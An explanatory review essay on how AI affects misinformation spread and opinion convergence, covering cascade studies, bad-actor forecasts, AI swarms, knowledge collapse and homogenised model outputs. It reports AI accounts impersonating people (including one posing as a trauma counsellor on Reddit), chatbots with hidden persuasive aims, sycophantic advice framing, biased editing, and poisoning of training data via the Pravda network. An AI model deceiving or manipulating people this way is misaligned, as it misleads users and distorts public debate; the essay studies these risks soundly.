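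In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data. Large cascades tend to have more steps than small ones whatever their content, so a difference in shape may only reflect a difference in size. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. False news still produced larger cascades, but it probably spread by much the same process as true news and was just more contagious on average. The differences Goel and colleagues had found between videos, pictures, news and petitions remained when cascades of the same size were compared.

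If the 70 percent figure applied directly to R, a false story would have an R of 0.85 when a true one had an R of 0.5. The average total would rise from 2 posts to 6.7, and both stories would still die out. Juul and Ugander suggest that reducing the average contagiousness of false news may be enough to limit it. A platform could try this by making people open an article before they share it, and it would not need to find and block routes that only falsehoods take.

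All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. Romanishyn, Malytska and Goncharuk (2025), in *AI-driven disinformation*, nevertheless combine the 2018 result with the growth of AI-written news sites and warn of a "perfect storm". The 2018 study compared false stories with true ones, so it gives no reason to think that AI-written falsehoods spread better than human-written ones. Platforms have also changed. In 2011, Twitter users mostly saw posts from accounts they followed. TikTok's algorithm shows users many posts from strangers, so a video can reach millions of people without being passed from friend to friend.

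### A forecast with a date

In January 2024, Johnson, Sear and Illari predicted in *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* that "bad-actor-AI" attacks would happen almost daily by the middle of that year. Few other warnings about AI misinformation include a date by which they can be checked. The lead author, the physicist Neil Johnson, also criticised Haldane and May's banking model.

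The forecast comes from an escalation curve. If the first gap between attacks lasts τ days, the nth gap lasts τ × n^(−β) days, where β measures how quickly the attackers pull ahead of the defenders. With a first gap of 100 days and a β of 1, the second gap is 50 days, the third is about 33 and the hundredth is one day. The rationale is that attackers learn from each success faster than defenders can respond, so the next success comes sooner.

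AI misuse was "too new to have any reliable event data", so Johnson and colleagues took the curve's parameters from two other kinds of attack. GW Today's *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024) identifies these as attacks by trading algorithms on US financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013. A first gap of 100 days also roughly matched the time between ChatGPT's launch and the wave of similar systems that followed.

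The predicted date depends heavily on β. Counting from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, a β of 1 puts the start of daily attacks in early May 2024, which matches the forecast. A β of 1.1 moves the date to early January, and a β of 0.9 to late November, after the US election. But the article puts the logarithm of β at about 2, which would make β about 100 and start daily attacks in March 2023, six months before the researchers submitted the article. This may be a slip in notation, but readers can't derive the published date from the published numbers. The date also moved before publication, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted daily activity by early 2024 in an August 2023 preprint.

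The forecast is even harder to score because the article defines a bad-actor community (one where at least two of the latest 20 posts contain hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism) but not an attack. A single AI-written post, a fake video and a six-month campaign might each count as one. If one post is enough, the forecast was certainly right and had probably come true before it was published. If it meant a new campaign every day that reached a large audience, the record doesn't support it. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations since the start of the year and had seen none use its models to build a viral audience. OpenAI can see only its own users, but its count over those nine months is far below one operation a day.

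The article's prediction about tools was easier to check. Johnson and colleagues expected bad actors to prefer basic models such as GPT-2, which run on a laptop and have no safety filters. Many of the campaigns exposed since then used ChatGPT, but OpenAI's reports were unlikely to reveal anyone using GPT-2.

### AI in the 2024 elections and after

Researchers who studied the 2024 elections found AI-made falsehoods in many countries but little evidence that the falsehoods changed a result. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined (*AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, 2024). Meta reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

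In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined political uses of AI from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the rest, they argued that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption.

These counts miss a lot, because AI-written text from an unknown account is harder to notice than a fake video of a famous politician, and researchers can't see most private messages. Counting fakes also doesn't measure their effect on votes. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 percent of the vote, which shows only that the fake didn't defeat a strong candidate. In a close race, the result alone wouldn't show whether such a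 video had changed the outcome.

### Swarms of false people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier influence campaigns are a poor guide to AI-run ones because they depended on people. Its first example is a large operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human operators are expensive and slow to adapt, and AI could remove both limits.

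A swarm, as the term is used here, is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The accounts need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Their main danger is that they could make it look as if many independent people, including people on both sides of a dispute, had reached the same opinion, rather than that they would write more false stories.

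This would matter most for threshold contagion. Someone who ignores one stranger may be persuaded when five apparent members of her own community agree, and a swarm could supply all five. The low R of ordinary links would offer little protection, because R treats each contact's influence as independent. This is the best argument that the Twitter record understates the danger, though it depends on people trusting accounts whose owners they have never met.

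Misinformation can also reach people without anyone sharing it. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have few human visitors and publish the same articles at hundreds of web addresses. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training data for language models. If the strategy works, people would encounter the false claims in a chatbot's answers.

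They present these harms as conditional claims, and later work has found little evidence of fully autonomous swarms. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found "no clear evidence" that such swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first. Only 36 percent of people in the UN telecommunications agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But the people online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, and radio talk shows pick up what they post. A false consensus online could therefore reach people who are offline through radio.

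There is better evidence that AI helps campaigns produce material. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wack and colleagues of a state-backed campaign that ran a website posing as an American news outlet. After the site adopted AI tools, it published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The study does not show that more people read the site's articles.

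AI accounts can also pass as people. In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for months. Some accounts used invented personal histories, and one of these posed as a trauma counsellor. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as human comments did. However, users go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so they were an unusually receptive audience.

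In October 2026, OpenAI described two campaigns that reached very different numbers of people, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recirculated nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice.

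In both campaigns, AI wrote the material cheaply, but the operators had to find an audience by other means. They had the most success when they worked through organisations and outlets that looked credible, which fits the finding that large cascades depend on large broadcasters. Two campaigns are too few to establish this pattern, and OpenAI chose which ones to describe.

### Does supply or attention set the limit?

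In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personalised were overblown. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could ever read, so a larger supply adds little. Forgers could already make convincing fakes, and many successful falsehoods need no forgery. Personalised political messages have not proved much more persuasive than good general ones, and they still have to reach the right person.

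Their case rests on evidence that a few people consume most misinformation. Grinberg and colleagues found in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019) that 1 percent of the users they studied accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. If those users sought out the stories because they already agreed with them, much of what looks like contagion is people with similar views making similar choices, like the office workers who adopted an AI assistant without influencing one another.

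Suppose a woman sees 200 posts a day, two of them false, and AI multiplies the number of false posts on the platform by ten. If her feed were a random sample of everything posted, she would now see about 18 false posts a day. If the feed picks posts like those she has read before, she may still see only two. The argument about demand therefore depends on how platforms choose what to show, which they can change quickly.

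After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that AI had mattered much less than many had feared. Their argument is convincing for false stories that compete for space in a feed, but weaker for swarms, because someone who never looks for misinformation can still notice what her neighbours seem to think.

It is also weaker for conversations with chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that argued for one candidate. In the United States, an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A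 campaign would first have to get its opponents' voters to talk to its chatbot, so attention is still the bottleneck unless the message comes from an assistant that people already use.

### A tipping point for shared errors

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a society whose members already get information from AI. People pick up errors from AI and from one another, and AI then learns from what people write. In each round, the average error in society becomes

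(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × society's last error + μ × (1 − κ) × AI's last error].

Here μ is the share of information that comes from AI, α is how strongly people amplify one another's errors, δ is the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting, and κ is the share of AI's errors that a regulator filters out beforehand. AI's next error is a mixture of its own last error and society's.

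Errors die out if (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so this threshold works much like an R of 1. Bos and Bosi use it to calculate the minimum filtering needed to keep errors from growing. They conclude that in a society that would be stable without AI, greater reliance on AI requires stronger filters.

Their own stability condition undermines this conclusion. Without AI, the society is stable when (1 − δ)α is below 1. With AI, the condition instead uses a weighted average of (1 − δ)α and (1 − δ)(1 − κ). The second term is below 1 whenever people correct any errors, so if the first is also below 1, the average must be too. In this model, greater use of AI therefore cannot by itself destabilise a stable society, and no filtering is required to keep it stable. For example, if α is 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the value is 0.96 without AI and 0.88 when half of all information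 comes from unfiltered AI. It falls because AI replaces gossip that amplifies errors more strongly.

AI can cause a collapse only if it also changes how people behave. In an extension of the model, people check less when AI is widespread and unreliable. If AI supplies a fifth of all information in the same example and δ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the number rises to 1.04 and errors grow. The danger therefore depends on how far AI discourages checking, which can't be worked out from the mathematics.

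Surveys could give a rough value for μ, although an hour with a chatbot is not equivalent to an hour of news. Experimenters could estimate δ for particular claims by testing how often people check and correct them. The amplification factor, α, is much harder to estimate because it describes the growth of error in people's beliefs, and there is no common scale for adding up a wrong date and a false story about vaccines. The R of about 0.5 for Twitter links can't be used instead, because it counts reposts. The model defines error as the distance between what people believe and the truth, which researchers can calculate only for questions with known answers. Even with good estimates, they would struggle to tell 0.96 from 1.04, just as epidemiologists struggled to tell whether R for COVID-19 was above 1. The model therefore can't forecast a collapse, though it helps to explain how one could happen.

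### What data would decide the matter

Outside researchers often can't see how a post travelled. X, Bluesky and Threads credit every reshare to the original poster, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), so a long chain of people can look like one big broadcast. Researchers can try to reconstruct the chain, but this takes many assumptions, and the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. Goel and colleagues used follower lists and timing, and estimated that they identified the right source about 95 percent of the time. Platforms could do better because they know what each user saw before sharing.

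A platform could also separate contagion from shared taste by hiding a user's share from some randomly chosen followers and seeing how many post the story anyway. It could test for threshold contagion by showing users a harmless true post with one, two or five endorsements from people like them. If five endorsements worked far more than five times as well as one, swarms would be much more dangerous than we would estimate from R.

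The dispute over supply needs a different test. When a platform finds a network of AI accounts, it could remove the accounts from different regions at randomly chosen times and count how many false stories people in each region read. Simon, Altay and Mercier would be wrong about that network if the number fell roughly in line with the supply, and right if people read other false stories instead. The platform would also have to survey people's beliefs, since someone can read a false story without believing it.

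A forecast like Johnson's would be worth making again if forecasters decided in advance what to count. For example, they could predict how many campaigns OpenAI, Google and Meta will report in 2027, counting only those that used AI and reached more than a million people. They could then compare their prediction with a guess that the number will be the same as in 2026.

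## What opinion models predict when everyone consults the same AI

Unlike a false story, a popular AI assistant already has an audience. If millions of people ask it about a tax or a war, its answers could make their opinions more alike, even if no one persuades a friend. In models of opinion dynamics, whether the population ends up with one opinion or many depends largely on the rule for how people change their minds each round.

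### Three rules for changing one's mind

In the DeGroot model, the simplest opinion model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. If the network connects everyone, repeated averaging leads to a single shared opinion. Modelers can add an AI assistant as a contact that everyone listens to and whose own opinion never changes. The group then converges on the AI's opinion, whatever people thought at the start.

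In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, as *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes it, each person also has a private opinion that never changes, and the opinion they express is a mixture of that and what their contacts express. The group usually doesn't reach consensus unless the private opinions carry no weight, according to *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), which applies these equations to groups of AI agents.

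In bounded-confidence models, people consider only opinions close to their own. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) explains that this limit, the "confidence radius", produces stable clusters of opinion.

Suppose Nora's support for a new tax is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, Tom's is 80, and the AI always answers 60. Each round, both move 10 percent of the way to the AI's answer. After one round they are at 24 and 78, so the gap between them has fallen from 60 to 54. It keeps shrinking by a tenth each round. After ten rounds it is 21, or 35 percent of the original, and it continues toward zero. The spread of opinion among a million people would shrink by the same percentages if they all moved this way.

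Now suppose each person also moves 10 percent of the way back to their original view each round. Nora settles at 40, halfway between her original view and the AI's, because the two pulls balance there. Tom settles at 70, so the gap between them is 30, half its original size. In general, the share of the spread that survives is the pull toward the original view divided by the sum of the two pulls. If the pull toward the original view is only 1 percent, about 9 percent of the spread survives.

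Whether a model predicts total or partial convergence therefore depends on one assumption about whether people keep returning to views of their own. A short study could easily miss a weak pull back toward those views. After ten rounds, 35 percent of the spread in opinion would remain with no pull, and 37 percent with a pull of 1 percent.

In a bounded-confidence model, people heed only answers close enough to their own view. If the limit is 25 points, Tom moves to 60, but Nora ignores the AI and stays at 20. An assistant that adapted to her could still bring her to 60 by answering 40 until she had nearly reached it, then answering 60.

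Convergence is not always harmful. If a question has a correct answer and the AI gives it, people who converge on that answer become better informed.

### When the AI learns from its users

So far the AI's answer has stayed fixed, but developers train new models partly on text that people wrote, sometimes with an AI's help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares a fixed shared assistant, a shared one retrained on its users' writing, and personal assistants that learn partly from their own user. The paper models writing style, but its equations also apply to Nora's and Tom's opinions.

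If the shared AI learns equally from both people, its answer drifts from 60 to 50, and they settle at 35 and 65. The gap between them is still 30, because retraining shifts both opinions by the same amount. If each person instead has a personal assistant that takes two-thirds of its new training from its own user and one-third from everyone, they settle at 27.5 and 72.5.

| Assumptions | Nora | Tom | Gap |
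|---|---|---|---|
| Starting views | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Fixed AI, no pull home | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Fixed AI, people heed only answers within 25 points | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Fixed AI, equal pull home | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Shared AI retrained on both users, equal pull home | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Personal AIs, equal pull home | 27.5 | 72.5 | 45 |

Retraining the assistant leaves variety unchanged only if everyone is equally inclined to conform. In simulations of 100 authors whose inclination to conform differed, the retrained assistant left less variety than the fixed one. Fully personal assistants left roughly three times as much variety as assistants all trained on the same pooled text.

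Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose how far to conform. Writing like the AI makes an author's text easier to read, but it also makes other authors stand out less, an effect the author ignores. If clarity has a weight of 3, and keeping one's own style and standing out from others each have a weight of 1, authors move two-thirds of the way to the AI's style, but the group would do best if they moved halfway. The two firms that bought the same hiring algorithm faced a similar problem. If nobody values standing out, the convergence is useful standardisation. The weights are illustrative, and the researchers say that their simulations are not calibrated forecasts.

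### Knowledge collapse

Retraining can also remove rare ideas. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents all knowledge as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Each round, 25 simulated people can pay for a random sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper one from an AI that covers only the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more for samples that bring public knowledge closer to the full curve, so they have a reason to look for rare knowledge when little of it is public.

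That incentive was not enough. Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.09 when the AI offered no discount, 0.22 when AI samples were 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. (The paper calls the last result 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every ten rounds, a new generation assumes existing public knowledge is all there is, and the AI's range narrows to match. Without new generations, the tails still get thinner, but the loss does not keep growing. Peterson also assumes that the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two-fifths of the curve. When the AI covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal.

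Peterson gives some evidence that AI underrepresents rare items. When two small language models each listed twenty languages 100 times, Italian appeared 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have slightly more users than Italian. This shows a strong bias towards the familiar in two old models, but it does not establish where the cut-off should be for current ones.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and that contribution disappears if AI agents solve the problem for them. In the extreme case, according to MIT Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's general knowledge gradually vanishes. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously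 but objects that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also considers the model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend.

In the model that Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulate in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, more reliance on AI makes the outcome gradually worse, without a tipping point. This is because the equations have only one equilibrium, which is stable at every level of reliance above zero. Yet they describe a critical level of reliance beyond which human thinking, data and AI all deteriorate together. They present the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated.

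Feedback can occur even without retraining, because many AI systems look up web pages before they answer, so an article that draws on one AI answer can influence the next. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag this article. Writers who rely on Google's top results create a similar loop, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

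### Would several different models help?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested retraining on actual but tiny language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, then divided it again as the next training data. They then measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

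A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. A group of four did best on average over ten rounds. A group of 16 started badly because each model had little training data, but it improved over time. Using several models still helped when the researchers replaced 10 percent of the AI-written text with original text each round. With somewhat larger models, the single model deteriorated more and the advantage of using several grew.

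This is good evidence that the best number of models depends on how long the loop runs. It is much weaker evidence about society, because the experiment included no people and a model can predict Wikipedia text well without preserving a wide range of ideas. The largest models also had only about 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the researchers estimate that current commercial models have trillions.

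### When AI edits what people tell each other

An AI can also influence opinion without anyone asking for its view. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to abortion, gun control and every other topic except atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in similar directions, so switching models might not avoid the problem.

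The researchers then added the editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People respond to edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again, so a small bias can build up. If the average original opinion is 40 and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 60, one round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points. In a simple network of equally stubborn people, the average opinion eventually shifts by 1.8 points if people give their original views half the weight, and by 9.5 points if they give those views a tenth of the weight.

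In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure depends on the researchers' assumptions. The network and the edits came from data, but the researchers chose the users' original opinions and guessed how stubborn they were. They also assumed that some users, 60 percent in the main comparisons, had the AI edit every post.

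Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. When they reproduced it for 78 posts about abortion, most of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post's stance, compared with 35 percent for pro-choice posts. The bias came mainly from one line in which X instructed Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives, and without that line it was no longer statistically significant. A platform could therefore change the direction of such a bias by rewriting a sentence, although the researchers did not test whether readers changed their minds.

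### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them with added authority, and then learns the strengthened beliefs. Eventually a population could become fixed on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift. The researchers went further than most of this work by testing their idea on records of actual use.

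In one mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and from an AI that pools everyone's estimates. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, but it already includes what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means considering another's estimate as reliable as one's own. If the product is above 1, confidence grows each time estimates pass from the people to the AI and back, much as an infection grows when R is above 1. Early measurements then swamp later ones, and the group locks in without ever reaching the exact truth. If the product is below 1, the group reaches it. With 100 people, trust of just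 over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI's trust in each of 100 people were 0.01, lock-in would require them to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. If 100 people's first measurements have independent errors of about 10 points each, their average is off by about 1 point, so a group that locked in on it would be permanently but only slightly wrong. Lock-in would do more damage if the early measurements were biased in the same direction.

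The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 people repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their views. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played every part. On all four topics, taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, the views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, they started around the middle and ended near 0.9.

Simple averaging cannot explain that move, because it leaves the group's average opinion unchanged. The language model must have added something when it summarised or revised the views. The researchers had also told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so some of the convergence was built in. Pohl and colleagues found that simulated people took neutral positions too often, which is another reason not to assume that real people would behave the same way.

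### What the ChatGPT records showed

For the real-world test, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches.

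For their main measure of diversity, the researchers took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch of the concept tree that contains each pair. The score is 1 when the concepts are unrelated, so that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 when they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 means a typical pair shares a branch of about 1,000 concepts. They concentrated on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

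They expected diversity to fall over time, and it did among GPT-4 users. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users, it rose on the main measure, but the direction varied across measures. Diversity tended to rise with use among light users, perhaps because they were discovering new things to do with the site, and to fall with use among the heaviest users.

The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, it did after all three switches they could study. The results for one GPT-4 switch and one GPT-3.5-turbo switch were fairly consistent across measures. For the later GPT-3.5-turbo switch, most alternative measures showed no significant change, and one pointed upwards.

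To check whether this came only from a change in who used the site, they followed the top 1 percent of users and adjusted for time, language and other factors. The main measure, covering 181 of these users, fell after updates, but the drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). All six versions of the analysis showed a decline, and two were significant, but they are not independent confirmations because they reused much of the same data.

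The downturns could have other causes. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse others, which would change what people ask without changing what they believe. Users may also have moved particular tasks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or some other event around the same dates may have caused the downturns. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the downturns occurred and call the evidence early-stage.

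The measure also doesn't measure opinion well. If everyone asks about abortion, half to defend it and half to attack it, their concepts will look alike even though their views are opposed. People who agree about everything could still ask about many subjects, so their concepts would look different. The data therefore show changes in what some people discussed with ChatGPT, but they don't show that those people's beliefs converged, or that they converged on something false.

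The study also did not trace users' words into the new versions' training data, a link the feedback explanation requires. An AI company could test that link by training two otherwise identical versions, one with recent user conversations and one without, and assigning users to them at random. If only the version trained on those conversations reduced the variety of users' views, the lock-in hypothesis would have much stronger support.

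### Which numbers come from people?

The immediate influence of an AI's answer is the most directly measured part of these models. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) estimated how much weight participants gave to AI recommendations when judging whether people in photographs were over 21. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher gave it about 0.03 more weight on a scale from 0 to 1, while those 10 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.03 less. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers changed people's beliefs more, and that people followed the AI more readily on claims they could verify. Because the AI's influence varies in these ways, no single figure for it, such as 10 percent, fits every person and question.

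Conversation can produce larger shifts. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) changed their belief by 15.8 percentage points on average, but this counts movement in either direction, and some of the chatbots had a hidden aim. AI may also influence people's opinions without changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody.

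Two common assumptions look doubtful. In most of the models, trust in the AI stays constant, but participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adjusted their trust when they received feedback on its answers. In many models, the AI also gives everyone the same answer, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 participants that the AI framed its advice to favour what each person was already inclined to do. Nora and Tom might therefore hear different answers from the same assistant, which would slow their convergence or even prevent it.

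The other numbers are mostly guesses, including how strongly AI learns from its users, how much rare knowledge it leaves out, and how long a "round" lasts. A round could be a day or a year, so even a correct model would not show when opinions will converge. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments that support the Friedkin-Johnsen model for people who influence one another, but those experiments do not measure how strongly people who consult an AI for years are pulled back toward their original opinions.

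Researchers could estimate that pull by asking randomly chosen regular users to stop consulting the assistant for a while. In the worked example, someone with a 10 percent pull toward their original view would move 65 percent of the way back to it in ten rounds without the AI. With a 1 percent pull they would move about 10 percent of the way back, and with no pull their view would stay where it was when they stopped.

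## Have writing and ideas become more alike since ChatGPT?

Opinion models predict convergence under some assumptions and lasting variety under others, so only data can show what is happening. Researchers have compared large collections of text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because they concern three different claims: that AI models give similar answers, that people who use AI produce similar work, and that people's opinions are becoming alike.

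Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Similar answers from AI can make people's opinions more alike only if people ask for the answers, use them largely unchanged and come to believe them. Someone might have an AI draft a complaint to the council and then rewrite half of it, without changing their opinion of the council.

Researchers often skip these steps. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by the fear that human thought will become homogeneous, but it measured sameness only in what AI models write. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) claims in its subtitle that AI models flatten public debate, but it compared essays by AI with essays by people and did not measure any change in public debate.

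### Measuring variety

Most of these studies turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Its average over all pairs of texts is a simple measure of how alike the texts are. Subtracting that average from 1 gives roughly Rao's quadratic entropy, a measure of diversity that ecologists also use.

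A single measure of variety can hide whether one idea dominates. Suppose 100 people write a metaphor about time, and 80 compare it to a river, 10 to a thief and 10 to a weaver. The effective number of ideas is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety. It is calculated as exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each idea's share, and here it is 1.9. A group split equally between the river and the weaver has almost the same effective number, 2.0, even though neither idea dominates. Researchers therefore need to report the share of the most common idea as well.

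Effective rank applies the same formula to the directions in which embeddings vary. It counts the independent ways in which texts differ but does not measure how far apart they are. The choice of measure can reverse a result. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected AI-generated metaphors on 12 topics in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). Metaphors about time were among the least varied by average similarity but among the most varied by effective rank.

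### Do AI models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 AI models 100 open-ended questions from real users, 50 times each. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave the same nine-word motto.

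Whether a score of 0.8 is surprisingly high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers from any writers who stay on topic would score higher. Two mottos for the same page, for example, share a subject, a length and a tone even when they express different ideas.

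They therefore took answers from 43 of the original models, sorted them by idea, and compared only answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. A typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs score above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the answers, compared with about one pair in 2,000 for answers to unrelated questions. Jiang and colleagues reported 61 percent, with a setting meant to increase variety. Changing the null model from unrelated questions to different ideas on the same question thus reduces the excess from a factor of more than 1,000 to a factor of two or three.

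Even the fairer null model is imperfect. People sometimes have the same idea too, so human answers might be more alike than pairs chosen for their different ideas. But people's styles may also vary more than AI models' do, which would make human answers less alike. Settling this requires human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that an AI had written most of the submissions, and discarded them.

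Critics of Jiang and colleagues also found that the models repeat themselves. In their sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, 80.5 percent used a river, compared with 90.2 percent in the original models' answers. They objected that Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, when there was one dominant image and many rare ones. Time as a river is also a very old human metaphor, so the models may have learned it from people.

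*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people without using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and so on in one word, in up to 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 percent of those for tools. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. On average, the models gave the top answer 63 percent of the time, compared with the 12 percent expected if they had picked words in proportion to how common they are.

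The sameness may start early in a model's development. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) trained a model on a small set of instructions that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river, and used the sandwich metaphor only when the set included five to seven copies of it. They conclude that models probably learn the metaphors they use most from the large body of text used in initial training, and that later training brings these out. If so, adding more varied examples at the end of training would not be enough to fix the problem.

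Rewording a request can make models' responses somewhat less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

### Does AI make people's work more alike?

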